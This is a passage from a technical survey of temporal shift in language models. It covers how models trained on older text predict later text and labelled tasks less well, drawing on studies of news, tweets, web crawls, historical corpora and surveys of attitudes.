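The gap between the models grew fastest on proper nouns and numbers. The outdated model did badly on the names of people whose position had changed, such as Pompeo and Jair Bolsonaro, who won Brazil's presidential election in 2018. But common nouns contributed most to the overall trend, because there are so many of them. The model's performance also worsened faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics.

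### Copying an unfamiliar word from the context

Lazaridou and colleagues separately examined "emerging new words", which they defined as words that occur at least 50 times in the test articles and are either absent from the training text or at least five times less frequent there. This includes old words that had become common. The researchers found 287 such words with 87,636 mentions, among them "Novichok" and "Ardern", the surname of New Zealand's prime minister from late 2017. The outdated WMT model had a perplexity of 110 on these words, about five times its average.

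The perplexity depended heavily on whether the word had already appeared in the article:

| Use of the emerging word in an article | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| First use | 695 |
| Second use, with the first still in the model's memory | 76 |
| Second use, with the first no longer in memory | 2,719 |

Once the word had occurred, the model could predict it much better without any change to its weights, because transformers can copy a word from earlier in the text. The memory in this experiment held 1,600 earlier tokens. Current models can process hundreds of thousands, so the first use will nearly always still be in the context.

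The figure of 2,719 probably overstates what the memory contributes. An average WMT article has about 550 words, so a second use this far from the first can occur only in an unusually long article, which means the two kinds of second use come from different articles. A word that returns after so long may also have little to do with the sentences around it. Copying also doesn't help the model predict a word's first use, where it can rely only on what it learned from older text.

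Emerging words account for little of the overall gap because they make up well under 1% of the test text. If the outdated model had predicted them as easily as the average word, its perplexity on WMT would have been only about 1% lower, while the gap was 6.3%. Most of the gap must come from other words, presumably familiar ones in new proportions and combinations.

### Larger models and continued updating

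Increasing the outdated model's size by 60%, to 448 million parameters, lowered its perplexity by 5.5%, but its disadvantage from lacking recent data still grew at about the same rate over the two years. By late 2019, the smaller model trained on recent data outperformed the larger one trained without it.

Lazaridou and colleagues had more success with dynamic evaluation, which continues training during the test. The model reads the test articles in order of date. After each has been scored, a few steps of training adjust the weights to predict it better, in the direction

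θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α · ∇Lₜ(θₜ),

where θₜ stands for the weights before article t, Lₜ for the loss on that article and α for the size of the step. The score on an article therefore never benefits from training on that article.

Updating the outdated model on new text as it arrived lowered its perplexity on WMT only from 22.45 to 22.17. The drop was much larger for emerging words, from 110 to 66, and for their first use in an article, from 695 to 357. When one of these words appeared in a new article, the model had often already trained on earlier articles that contained it. On arXiv, perplexity fell from 23.07 to 20.98, below the up-to-date model's 21.38. The up-to-date model received no such updates, so some of this gain may come from extra practice on scientific abstracts rather than from more recent ones. Updating only the bias terms, about 198,000 numbers that the network adds at various points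 in its calculations, worked nearly as well as updating all the weights, and just as well on WMT.

On the two news collections, updating the model slowed the decline in its performance on later text but did not stop it. The updates also made the model worse at predicting text from before 2018, with a larger drop for older text. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Updating has also worked on social media. In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) trained a model on tweets up to the end of 2019, then updated it every three months with 4.2 million new ones. Their models predict a hidden word from the words on both sides, so they are scored by pseudo-perplexity, which is computed by hiding each token in turn. On tweets from a year after its last update, a model's pseudo-perplexity was 7.5% to 11.4% higher than on tweets from the last three months of its training data.

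Each update made the training data both larger and newer. To separate these effects, the team trained one model on twice as many tweets from the third quarter of 2021. On tweets from the fourth quarter, the extra third-quarter tweets lowered pseudo-perplexity from 4.565 to 4.534, while the same number of newer tweets lowered it to 4.463. Roughly 70% of the improvement from the newer tweets therefore came from their date.

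The models' predictions also show associations forming and fading. For the missing word in "I keep forgetting to bring a …", the top prediction was "bag" in early 2020 and "mask" in the middle of the year. By the end of the year, "mask" had dropped out of the top three. In "Looking forward to watching … Game tonight!", "Squid" became the top prediction only in the last quarter of 2021, after the release of the television series *Squid Game*, whose title combines two old words.

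### One model for each year of the web

These experiments compared models whose training text covered many years. In October 2026, Thomas and colleagues reported results for models each trained on a single year of text. They used three large collections of web text, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. All three are drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but are filtered differently. The collections begin in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025. The team trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens from each year of each collection.

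Let L(s, t) be the loss, meaning the logarithm of the perplexity, on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. The excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

This is the target drop, measured in loss. Suppose that two of the models had these losses (the numbers are invented):

| Trained on | Loss on 2015 text | Loss on 2020 text |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.10 | 3.08 |
| 2020 | 3.15 | 3.00 |

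ΔL(2015, 2020) is 3.08 − 3.00 = 0.08, so the 2015 model's perplexity on 2020 text is e^0.08 ≈ 1.08 times that of the 2020 model, or about 8% higher. In the other direction, ΔL(2020, 2015) is 3.15 − 3.10 = 0.05, or about 5%. The 2015 model's loss still falls slightly, from 3.10 on 2015 text to 3.08 on 2020 text, because the later text was easier for both models, and this hid the effect of the mismatch. Something similar could well happen with real web text, since Thomas and colleagues found that later pages were easier to compress.

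In all three collections, excess loss grew smoothly as the two years moved further apart. It was also greater from past to future than from future to past, as in the invented example.

This asymmetry is unsurprising, because people in 2020 still wrote about the events of 2015, while nobody in 2015 could write about those of 2020. Loureiro and colleagues had seen a similar pattern, but their later models had also trained on the earlier tweets. Training on a single year removes that explanation, though perhaps not entirely, because the year is that of the crawl, and a crawl from 2020 contains many much older pages. Some of the later models' advantage on earlier text may therefore come from training on text from that period.

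### What changed in the crawls

From 2013 onwards, pages in the crawls became longer, and their mix of topics and proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech moved steadily away from their starting point. These changes have little to do with new words. By one measure of meaning, the text within a collection changed over time as much as some pairs of collections differ from each other.

Some of this drift came from a change in the crawler rather than in the web itself. In 2017 Common Crawl began to include pages within two links of the million most popular websites. The number of distinct sites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two collections, and the mix of topics changed more sharply that year than in any other. If a model is trained on text from 2016 and tested on text from 2018, the source has therefore changed as well as the date. The scores that two of the collections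 use to filter pages for quality stayed almost constant, so stricter filtering doesn't seem to explain the drift.

The spread of machine-written text is a more recent change. Thomas and colleagues used a program to estimate the probability that a language model wrote a page. In FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, the average estimate was flat until OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and then rose sharply. DCLM-Baseline ends too early to show this. Four phrases associated with machine-written text, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", became more frequent at the same time.

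Neither measure is conclusive by itself, since detectors make mistakes and people can pick up phrases from chatbots. But both were flat before the release and rose after it, which is hard to explain without an increase in machine-written text. This increase may have sped up the long-term drift but can't account for it, because the drift began years earlier.

Older text can still be worth training on. In another experiment, the team trained some models on all FineWeb text up to a given year and others on only the last five years of that text. They then measured perplexity on text from the following year. Dropping the older text usually lowered perplexity on general web pages and on PubMed, a database of medical abstracts, but gave no clear advantage on arXiv. The team suggests sampling older text less often instead of discarding it.

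### Monthly updates over eleven years

Developers can bring a model up to date by retraining it from scratch or by updating the existing model on recent text. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 114 Common Crawl releases from May 2013 to July 2024. They pretrained models with 1 or 3 billion parameters on the first release, then updated them on each later release in turn. Some updates used only new text, while others also replayed old text. For comparison, they trained a series of models from scratch, with data cutoffs roughly two years apart.

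The table shows results for the larger models. Each number is a model's log-perplexity minus that of a reference model trained on all the months together, so a value of 0.1 means a perplexity about 10% higher. A few values are negative, partly because the updated models trained on up to twice as much text as the reference model.

| Method | Training tokens | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
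|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on new text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Updates on half new, half old text, in ever smaller steps | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Replaying old text almost eliminated the forgetting but made the model slightly worse on the current month. A model updated this way did as well as a retrained one on earlier months and better on current and later months, with 2.6 times less computation. However, the results in the last column hardly depend on the method. Developers can choose how much a model retains from earlier text, but none of these methods did much to prepare it for text from later months.

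Increasing model size didn't help with later months either. When the team updated both models on new text only, with a budget of 220 billion tokens, the value for later months was 0.154 for the smaller model and 0.161 for the larger, each compared with a reference of its own size. This agrees with Lazaridou and colleagues' finding from a much smaller increase in size.

The speed of change varied with the type of text. For models updated on new text only, log-perplexity relative to the reference was higher on later months than on the current month, by 0.156 for general web pages, 0.100 for news sites and 0.044 for Wikipedia. General web pages may change fastest partly because the crawler's choice of sites changes too.

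For the same reason, replay does not always help. It improved predictions of answers on a mathematics forum and of the documentation for NumPy, a programming library that is well represented in the older crawls. But it worsened predictions for Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and for PyTorch, a library released in 2016. Text from before 2016 contains nothing about PyTorch, so replaying it only took up training time.

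A crawl's date is also only a rough guide to what a model can learn from it. When Li and colleagues tested their models on the proper nouns in dated copies of Wikipedia, performance on a given month often peaked only once the models had trained on crawls from years later, even without replay. People keep writing about a fact long after it becomes known, so later crawls may contain more text about it.

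### Models trained only on historical text

Web crawls cover little more than a decade, but libraries allow much longer gaps. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931, and call such models "vintage". Vintage models are useful to historians and to anyone who wants to test forecasts on past events without the risk that the outcome was in the training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918, describes several series of models built for such forecasting tests. One of them, TiMaGPT, has twelve models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022.

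Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a 7.2-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They then measured how well it predicted one-line descriptions of 2,344 historical events, each followed by the year. It averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events up to 1913 and 1.60 for later ones (lower is better, as with perplexity). Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed no such rise across the same period. Part of TypewriterLM's rise may come from the dates, since a model trained only on text up to 1913 is likely to assign low probability to a number like 1964.

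Old and modern text differ in both style and subject matter, and Luo and colleagues tried to separate the two. They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, usually about an everyday activity. They removed the passages that required modern knowledge, then had a language model rewrite some of the rest in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The table shows the percentage of correct choices; guessing would give 25%.

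| Model | Original | Modern topics removed | Rewritten in older prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (text to 1913) | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| Talkie (text to 1930) | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Removing modern topics made almost no difference, whereas rewriting the passages helped TypewriterLM and hurt the modern models. A change in difficulty alone should have moved all the scores in the same direction. For everyday subjects, then, the wording mattered more than the topics. This may not hold for news, where much of the change involves names and events.

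Keeping later text out of these models is difficult. TypewriterLM, for example, generated the correct statement that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced the leak to a series of reports on mineral resources that began in 1882. The library catalogue listed every volume in the series under the date of the first, so later volumes passed the filter.

Classical Chinese books are even harder to date, because digital collections often give no date. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model only on text from before 1840. His first method dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. It assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth century, because his surname is also a dynasty's name. After redating the books, Liu trained a new model with 983 million parameters.

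Liu's test avoids some of the problems with lists of events. It uses a single chronicle of the Qing dynasty, compiled between 1914 and 1927, which recounts the years 1645 to 1911 in much the same official style. To allow for differences in difficulty, Liu divided his model's loss on each passage by a modern model's loss. The ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. With four other modern models in place of his own, the figure was between 0.99 and 1.01.

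He then trained two smaller models that differed only in whether their training text included an extra 2.7% of later material, mostly court records. The figure was 1.33 without this material and 1.16 with it. The two models performed almost identically on every decade up to the 1810s and diverged from the 1820s onward, when the added records begin. This is unusually direct evidence that a period is hard to predict because text about it is missing from the training data.

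The model's loss rose gradually, starting before the intended cutoff of 1840. Court historians compiled the records of a reign only after it had ended, and they did not finish those for the reign that began in 1820 until 1856. A collection of text written before 1840 therefore contains relatively little about the 1820s and 1830s. A web-trained model's data may have thin coverage of the last years before its cutoff for the same reason.

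Liu also trained a model without the books labelled as Qing, which left text from before 1644. Its loss on text about events after 1840 was 17% higher than that of the model trained on text up to 1840. Neither model's training data was meant to cover those events, but the model trained on text up to 1840 had learned how Qing officials wrote.

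## Temporal shift in labelled tasks: why some decay and others do not

A model that predicts later text less well may still classify it accurately. For example, a classifier that sorts reviews into praise and complaint needs only the words that express an opinion, which may stay the same while names and topics change. Other classifiers depend on the names and topics, and one went from excellent to no better than a coin toss within five years.

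### Eight tasks with the test period held fixed

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, ran more than 500 experiments to measure how much the speed of decay differs between tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, on eight tasks from four domains: Twitter, scientific papers, news and restaurant reviews. Of the two closest earlier studies, one covered only language modelling and the other covered a single classification task on Reddit.

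For each task, they divided the labelled data by date into training sets of about the same size and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each. They compared the copies on the same test data, so the differences between copies are target drops in Calderon and colleagues' sense. The table shows results on the most recent test period for the copies trained on the earliest and latest periods. The scores are F1 averaged across classes, except for summaries, which are scored with Rouge-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary.

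| Task | Earliest and latest periods | Trained on earliest | Trained on latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party of the US politician who wrote a tweet | 2015, 2020 | 48.4 | 78.0 |
| Publisher of a news article (one of three) | 2009–10, 2015–16 | 52.4 | 88.2 |
| Type of a technical term in an abstract | 1980–99, 2010–16 | 57.2 | 72.5 |
| Conference that published a paper (AAAI or ICML) | 2009–11, 2018–20 | 72.0 | 85.0 |
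| Main "frame" of a news article (one of 15) | 2009–10, 2015–16 | 26.0 | 33.4 |
| Type of a name in a tweet (person, organisation or place) | 2014, 2019 | 68.9 | 74.6 |
| Summary of a news article | 2009–10, 2015–16 | 29.0 | 31.8 |
| Star rating of a Yelp review | 2013, 2019 | 58.3 | 58.3 |

The party classifier trained on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on other tweets from that year and 43 points lower on tweets from 2020. About 13 of those points reflect harder test data, since the classifier trained on tweets from 2020 scored only 78.0 on that year's tweets. The remaining 30 come from training on the wrong year. Training on the wrong year lost more points in the other direction. The classifier trained on tweets from 2020 scored 45.8 on tweets from 2015, 46 points below the one trained on tweets from 2015.

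To compare tasks with a single number, Luu and colleagues defined a temporal degradation score. Let S(s, t) be the score on period t of a model trained on period s, and let

D(s, t) = [S(t, t) − S(s, t)] · sign(s − t).

The bracket is the drop in score from training on s instead of t. The sign makes this drop negative when the training data are older than the test data and positive when they are newer, so a steady drop in both directions forms one rising line. The degradation score for period t is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the values of D. Suppose that on data from 2018, models trained on 2017, 2018 and 2019 score 74, 80 and 76. The values of D are then −6, 0 and 4. The slope is 5, so each year between the training and test data lowers the score by about 5 points. The degradation score for a task is the average over all its test periods.

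The scores ranged from 7.72 points per year for political party to 0.26 for Yelp ratings, the only task with no statistically significant trend. The score was 5.46 for publisher, 1.38 for summarisation, 0.98 for news frames and 0.96 for types of name. Even about one point a year can matter, because the three best systems on the leaderboard for the summarisation data were within one point of each other.

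A low degradation score can also mean that a model had little accuracy to lose. The frame classifier reached only 33.4 when trained on the same period as the test data, and it lost 7.4 points, or over a fifth, when trained on the earliest period. Its degradation score of 0.98 understates this relative loss.

### What label shift explains

In the party data, Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. This is a large label shift, but it can't account for much of the loss. Under pure label shift, the classifier would still recognise the same share of each party's tweets. If it recognised 94% of Republican tweets and 89% of Democratic ones, its average F1 with twice as many Republican tweets would be about 91, close to the actual 2015 figure. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 90, but the actual score was 48.4,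 about what random guessing would achieve.

The results for news support the same conclusion. Luu and colleagues balanced the three publishers in every period, so there was no label shift, but the publisher classifier decayed almost as fast as the party classifier. The proportions of the 15 frames changed considerably, but the frame classifier lost far fewer points.

For the party classifier, the link between words and party probably changed. The president was a Democrat in 2015 and a Republican in 2020, so an attack on the White House would have suggested a Republican author in the first year and a Democratic one in the second. No author's label changed, because the researchers had excluded politicians who switched parties, but the probability of each party given the same words did, which makes this concept shift. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate it from changes in the language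 itself, which they consider difficult.

How fast the language changes only partly explains why some tasks decay more than others. Measured by perplexity, tweets changed fastest of the four domains and restaurant reviews much more slowly, which fits the two extreme degradation scores. But the task of classifying names by type also used tweets, and its degradation score was an eighth of the party classifier's.

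### Deterioration and the gain from newer training data

In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2022), Agarwal and Nenkova argue that a fixed test period shows only whether a model with newer training data does better, not whether a model gets worse over time. They call a fall in one model's score over successive test periods "deterioration", and the gain from retraining on newer data "adaptation". These correspond to the source drop and the target drop, with dates in place of domains.

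They chose four tasks in which, they say, whether a label is correct doesn't depend on time: finding names in tweets, restoring capital letters in *New York Times* sentences, detecting negative Amazon reviews, and assigning *New York Times* articles to sections such as sport or arts. They trained a model on each period and tested it on all the later ones. The table shows F1 for RoBERTa. The oldest model was trained on the first period in the data and the newest on the last period before the final test.

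| Task | Oldest model, next period | Oldest model, final period | Newest model, final period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets (2014–2019) | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Capital letters (1987–2004) | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Negative reviews (2001–2018) | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Newspaper sections (1987–2004) | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

Averaged over all periods, RoBERTa's performance declined significantly only on newspaper sections, and it improved significantly on reviews. Retraining on newer data helped on all four tasks, with average gains ranging from 0.4 points for capital letters to 5.8 for newspaper sections.

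A model can't learn after training ends, so the rising scores on reviews and tweets must come from easier test data. It is unclear why later tweets are easier. Twitter raised its length limit in late 2017, and later tweets contain more names, but the oldest model scored no higher on tweets from 2018 than on earlier ones. Its score rose only on tweets from 2019, by 10 points. Monitoring this model's accuracy would have shown no sign of decay, although a newer model would have done better.

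Pretraining made a large difference. Agarwal and Nenkova repeated the experiments with a network trained only on the labelled examples. Its F1 fell from 21.8 to 10.1 for names between the first and last test years, and from 59.7 to 48.0 for newspaper sections. RoBERTa may have stayed steady on names because its pretraining data included text from the test years, but this overlap can't be the full explanation. GloVe, an older set of pretrained word vectors, predates nearly all the tweets, and a model built on it did not deteriorate significantly on names either. RoBERTa did deteriorate on newspaper sections, even though its pretraining came long after the articles.

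### Two tasks on the same tweets

Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, compared five tasks on Twitter with ten pretrained models. For each task, one copy of a model trained only on tweets from before the test period. Another trained on the same number of tweets from both periods, none of them in the part of the test set used to score it. The average advantage of the second copy, in points of accuracy or F1, was:

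| Task | Advantage of including tweets from the test period |
|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | 4.5 |
| Finding and classifying names | 2.4 |
| Deciding whether a name refers to a given person or thing | 1.7 |
| Classifying the topic | 0.8 |
| Classifying sentiment | −0.1 |

The drops were consistent across models for the first three tasks, but not for topic and sentiment. They may understate how much old training data hurts performance, because the second copy's data were only partly new. They also cover short periods, mostly about a year, which helps explain why they are so much smaller than the losses on political party.

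The most informative comparison is between names and topics, because both tasks use the same tweets. The language therefore changed in the same way for both, yet scores fell three times as much for names. Scores on different tasks are not strictly comparable, but it is hard to explain this difference except by what the tasks require.

Ushio and Camacho-Collados attribute the larger drops to named entities and events. They looked for tweets that every older copy had misclassified and every newer copy had classified correctly, and found 44 in the task of deciding what a name refers to. In one of them, the model had to decide whether "Priya" meant an Indian actress. The name referred to a character in a television series that was on air during the test period, which a model could hardly have learned from older tweets.

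The result for hate speech is harder to interpret because so little time had passed. The training tweets ran from September 2013 to 3 March 2015, and the test tweets from 4 to 14 March. The language can't have changed much overnight, but the topics people were discussing could have. Several of the tweets that the newer copies got right insulted a contestant on *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking competition. In one, the user wanted to slap her. A reader could judge that tweet without having watched the programme, so the newer training data may simply have taught the models that tweets about this contestant tended to be labelled hateful.

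Label shift also caused part of the drop, since hateful tweets were more common in the test period. When the researchers gave both copies the same proportion of hateful tweets, the newer copy's relative advantage fell from 5.2% to 3.1%, and it disappeared for two of the larger models.

### Where the evidence for a label lies

These three studies suggest that performance on a task decays slowly when the text contains the evidence for the label, and quickly when the model has to infer the label from temporary associations. A review that describes cold food and rude waiters is negative in any year. An article about an election may not reveal which newspaper published it, so a classifier must rely on what each newspaper covered and the style it used at the time.

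This differs from the condition that Agarwal and Nenkova used to choose their tasks. The evidence for a label can change over time even when the label doesn't. An article's publisher never changes, so the correctness of that label doesn't depend on time either, yet the publisher classifier was one of the two that decayed fastest.

Not all tasks about names decay quickly. Luu and colleagues give the example of a tweet that mentions "my twin sister, Finola". A model that has never encountered the name can still infer from the surrounding words that Finola is a person. That may be why performance at identifying the type of a name decayed so slowly in their study. In the tweet about Priya, by contrast, the answer depended on knowing what was on television.

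Decay is harder to explain for newspaper sections, because an article's subject is usually obvious from its opening, but RoBERTa still lost 8 points when trained on the oldest articles. One explanation is that the section reflects where an editor chose to file the story as well as its subject. The eight labels include both "Business" and "Financial", and a model cannot work out from an article's content which name the newspaper preferred in a given year.

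The words that express opinions also change, but more slowly, so sentiment models can still decay over longer periods. On Yelp, the age of the training data made no difference over six years, but on Amazon reviews from 2016–2018, the model trained on data from 2001–2003 scored 5 points lower than the one trained on data from 2013–2015.

This explanation remains a hypothesis because it was formed after seeing the results. None of these studies selected tasks to test it, and for some tasks, such as classifying news frames, it is debatable how much of the evidence for the label is in the text.

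### Close fit and fast decay

If temporary associations cause the decay, then a model that exploits them better should be more accurate at first and lose more accuracy later. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) report this pattern for Amazon reviews in *Drift Happens*. They arranged their results in temporal drift matrices, following an earlier benchmark called Wild-Time. The entry Mᵢⱼ is the performance on period j of a model trained on all the data up to and including period i. Diagonal entries (i = j) measure performance on held-out data from the most recent training period, and entries with j > i measure performance on later periods. The decay is the difference between the averages of these two groups.

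The models predicted the star ratings of reviews from 2014 to 2023, grouped by half-year. The squared error was calculated separately for each rating from one to five stars and then averaged across the five, so that a growing share of five-star reviews could not by itself improve the score. Some models were small networks trained on RoBERTa's representations of the words, with RoBERTa's own weights kept fixed. Others were pretrained models, also with fixed weights, with a single trained layer on top. The table shows a selection.

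| Model | Error in latest training period | Error in later periods | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (BiLSTM-M) | 0.696 | 0.824 | 0.128 |
| Recurrent network (BiGRU-S) | 0.680 | 0.797 | 0.116 |
| Small transformer (TX-S) | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.090 |
| Network that ignores word order (FFN-M) | 0.757 | 0.834 | 0.077 |
| Frozen ModernBERT | 1.022 | 1.086 | 0.064 |
| Frozen DeBERTa-v3 | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 |

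The recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, fitted the training period closely and decayed fastest, while frozen DeBERTa-v3 decayed least. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the closely fitting models learn how people phrased reviews in the training years, and that this knowledge goes out of date first. They conclude that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust after deployment.

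A model that decays fast can still be the better choice, and a small decay may just mean that a model never learned much that could go out of date. Both recurrent networks in the table had lower errors on future reviews than DeBERTa-v3, because they started so far ahead. They did end up behind the models that ignore word order when trained only on the first half of 2014, with the least training data and the longest future to predict. With training data up to early 2017, the recurrent networks were ahead again.

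Frozen pretrained models were not steadier in general, either. In a second task, the models classified arXiv papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects. The measure was the probability that a model ranks a random paper on a subject above a random paper that isn't on it. Eighteen of the 20 models lost between 2.5 and 3.7 percentage points on later papers. The other two were both frozen. ELECTRA lost 7.3 points, and DeBERTa-v3, the steadiest model on reviews, lost 6.5.

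The other models' small losses fit the idea that the location of the evidence matters, since an abstract usually makes its subject clear. Luu and colleagues tested models on predicting which of two conferences had published a paper, which an abstract rarely states, and training on the oldest papers lowered F1 by 13 points. The measures and models differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Early modern Dutch

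Over centuries, spelling and grammar change as well as names and topics. Verkijk, Vossen and Sommerauer (2025), in *Language Models Lack Temporal Generalization and Bigger is Not Better*, worked with the archives of the Dutch East India Company, over 5 million handwritten pages from the 17th and 18th centuries. The task was to mark words that refer to events, such as a ship's departure or a mutiny. The researchers expected the concept of an event to be stable, even though the people and places were different.

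They used 15 annotated documents, fine-tuning on 14 and testing on the remaining one. Repeating this for each test document, with six pretrained models and five random starting points, produced 450 fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning and testing both used old text, so the largest time gap was between pretraining and fine-tuning, unlike in the studies above. For comparison, they also pretrained their own model, GloBERTise, only on text from the archive.

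| Model | Pretraining text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GloBERTise | The company's archive (6 GB) | 0.56 |
| mBERT | Modern, many languages | 0.50 |
| GysBERT | Dutch from 1500 to 1950 | 0.49 |
| GysBERT-v2 | The same, plus the archive | 0.48 |
| XLM-R | Modern, many languages (2.5 TB) | 0.46 |
| BERTje | Modern Dutch | 0.45 |
| RobBERT | Modern Dutch | 0.45 |

XLM-R has more than twice as many parameters as GloBERTise and was trained on roughly 400 times as much text, but it scored 10 points lower. It also did worse than mBERT, the smaller of the two multilingual models. In this comparison, greater size did not compensate for unfamiliar text. But all of these models are small by current standards, and they differ in design as well as size, so the result may not extend to much larger models.

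The title's claim about time is also stronger than the evidence supports, because period, genre and transcription errors may all have contributed to the losses. The texts are handwritten documents about trade and colonial administration, and the program that transcribed them made many errors. GysBERT was pretrained on text from the right centuries, but mostly on newspapers, books and journals, and it did no better than mBERT, which was pretrained on modern text. Within the archive, a document's date had no clear relation to the score. All three models with separately reported results did best on a document from 1707 and worst on one from 1713.

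### When people's answers change

The labels in the tasks so far stay correct permanently, but in the benchmark *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, October 2026) the correct answer to a question depends on the year. The benchmark uses 408 questions from two long-running international surveys of attitudes to subjects such as religion, gender roles and democracy. Each of its 10,360 pairs consists of one question asked in one country in an earlier and a later year. Six language models had to predict, without fine-tuning, the percentage of people who chose each answer in each year.

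The benchmark measures how far apart two sets of answers are by a normalised Wasserstein distance. For answers in equally spaced order, this is the average gap between the cumulative percentages. One question asked people in Bangladesh whether army rule is a good way to govern:

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Cumulative, 1996 | Cumulative, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0% | 13.1% |
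| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8% | 39.0% |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 100% | 100% |

The gaps in the first three rows are 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 points, so the distance is about 0.25. Saha and colleagues class a distance of 0.20 or more as a very strong shift. "Very bad" was still the most common answer in 2018, so a test that scored only the most common answer would have missed the change.

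To focus on change over time, the study kept only the three quarters of pairs for which a model's prediction, when it was not given a year, came closest to the answers from at least one survey. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate of the six models. Its predictions for both years were within 0.10 of the real answers in 80.3% of pairs where attitudes had hardly changed, and in 19.5% of pairs where they had shifted very strongly.

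Some of this decline comes from how the test works. No single prediction can be within 0.10 of two sets of answers that are more than 0.20 apart, so a model that gives the same prediction for both years must fail. But the models also changed their predictions too little between years. In 80% to 87% of the pairs with at least a moderate shift, a model's predictions for the two years were both closer to one year's answers than to the other's. When attitudes changed a lot, the models usually predicted the right direction of change but underestimated its size.

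The surveys ended in 2022, before any of the six models was released, so these errors are not failures to predict the future. The prompt also named the year, so the question was not ambiguous. When Saha and colleagues left the year out, the predictions matched the most recent survey best in fewer than half of cases. Naming the year improved predictions little or not at all on average, although naming the earlier year helped when attitudes had shifted very strongly.

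## Is a later period just another domain?

People's answers to a survey question can differ between 1996 and 2018, and they can also differ between two countries in the same year. It is therefore tempting to treat time as one more way of dividing text into domains, alongside topic, platform and genre. If that is right, temporal shift needs no theory or remedies of its own. The argument runs as follows:

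1. Any body of text with its own joint distribution p(x, y) is a domain.
2. Text from different periods has different joint distributions.
3. Each period is therefore a domain.
4. Whatever prepares a model for a new domain should therefore prepare it for a later period too.

Step 3 holds, but mainly because the formal definition of a domain is so broad. Step 4 has the practical consequences, and experiments only partly support it. The main obstacle is that most remedies for domain shift need text from the target domain, which is not available when the target is a future period.

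### Periods as domains

Several research teams treat periods as domains. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) describes each point in time as an "ordered domain", and Luu and colleagues treated each period as a domain when they continued pretraining a model on text from that period.

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of data that changes over time, that two successive months may have the same distribution and that a stream of dated text has no marked boundaries between domains. To apply methods that need domains, they slide a window along the data and treat each window position as one domain. Ten years of data and a three-year window give 10 − 3 + 1 = 8 overlapping domains, the first covering years 1 to 3 and the second years 2 to 4.

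The arbitrary length of a time window is a weak objection to treating time as a domain, because researchers draw the boundaries between sources just as freely, as when they split restaurant reviews by cuisine.

### The size of the drift and its causes

If a later period is just another domain, texts from different periods should differ about as much as texts from different sources. Thomas and colleagues tested this on their three collections of web text. They used a program that turns each document into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to documents with similar meanings. They then averaged the lists for each year and measured how far the average had moved since 2013.

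Within a single collection, the average position of the documents eventually moved about as far as the distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013, or about half the distance between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline that year. How closely the documents clustered changed much less, so the text had mostly shifted as a whole instead of spreading out.

This result shows that a decade can matter as much as the choice of collection. However, all three collections are filtered versions of the same archive, so they are probably much more alike than, say, court rulings and tweets. Two collections with the same average may also contain very different documents.

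Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021) made a comparison with a larger change of source in *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, using Reddit comments posted between March 2017 and February 2020. BERT, originally pretrained on books and Wikipedia, had a pseudo-perplexity of 19.54 on comments from political forums. After they continued its pretraining on a million comments, spread evenly over the three years, from two news forums, the figure fell by 57%, to 8.36.

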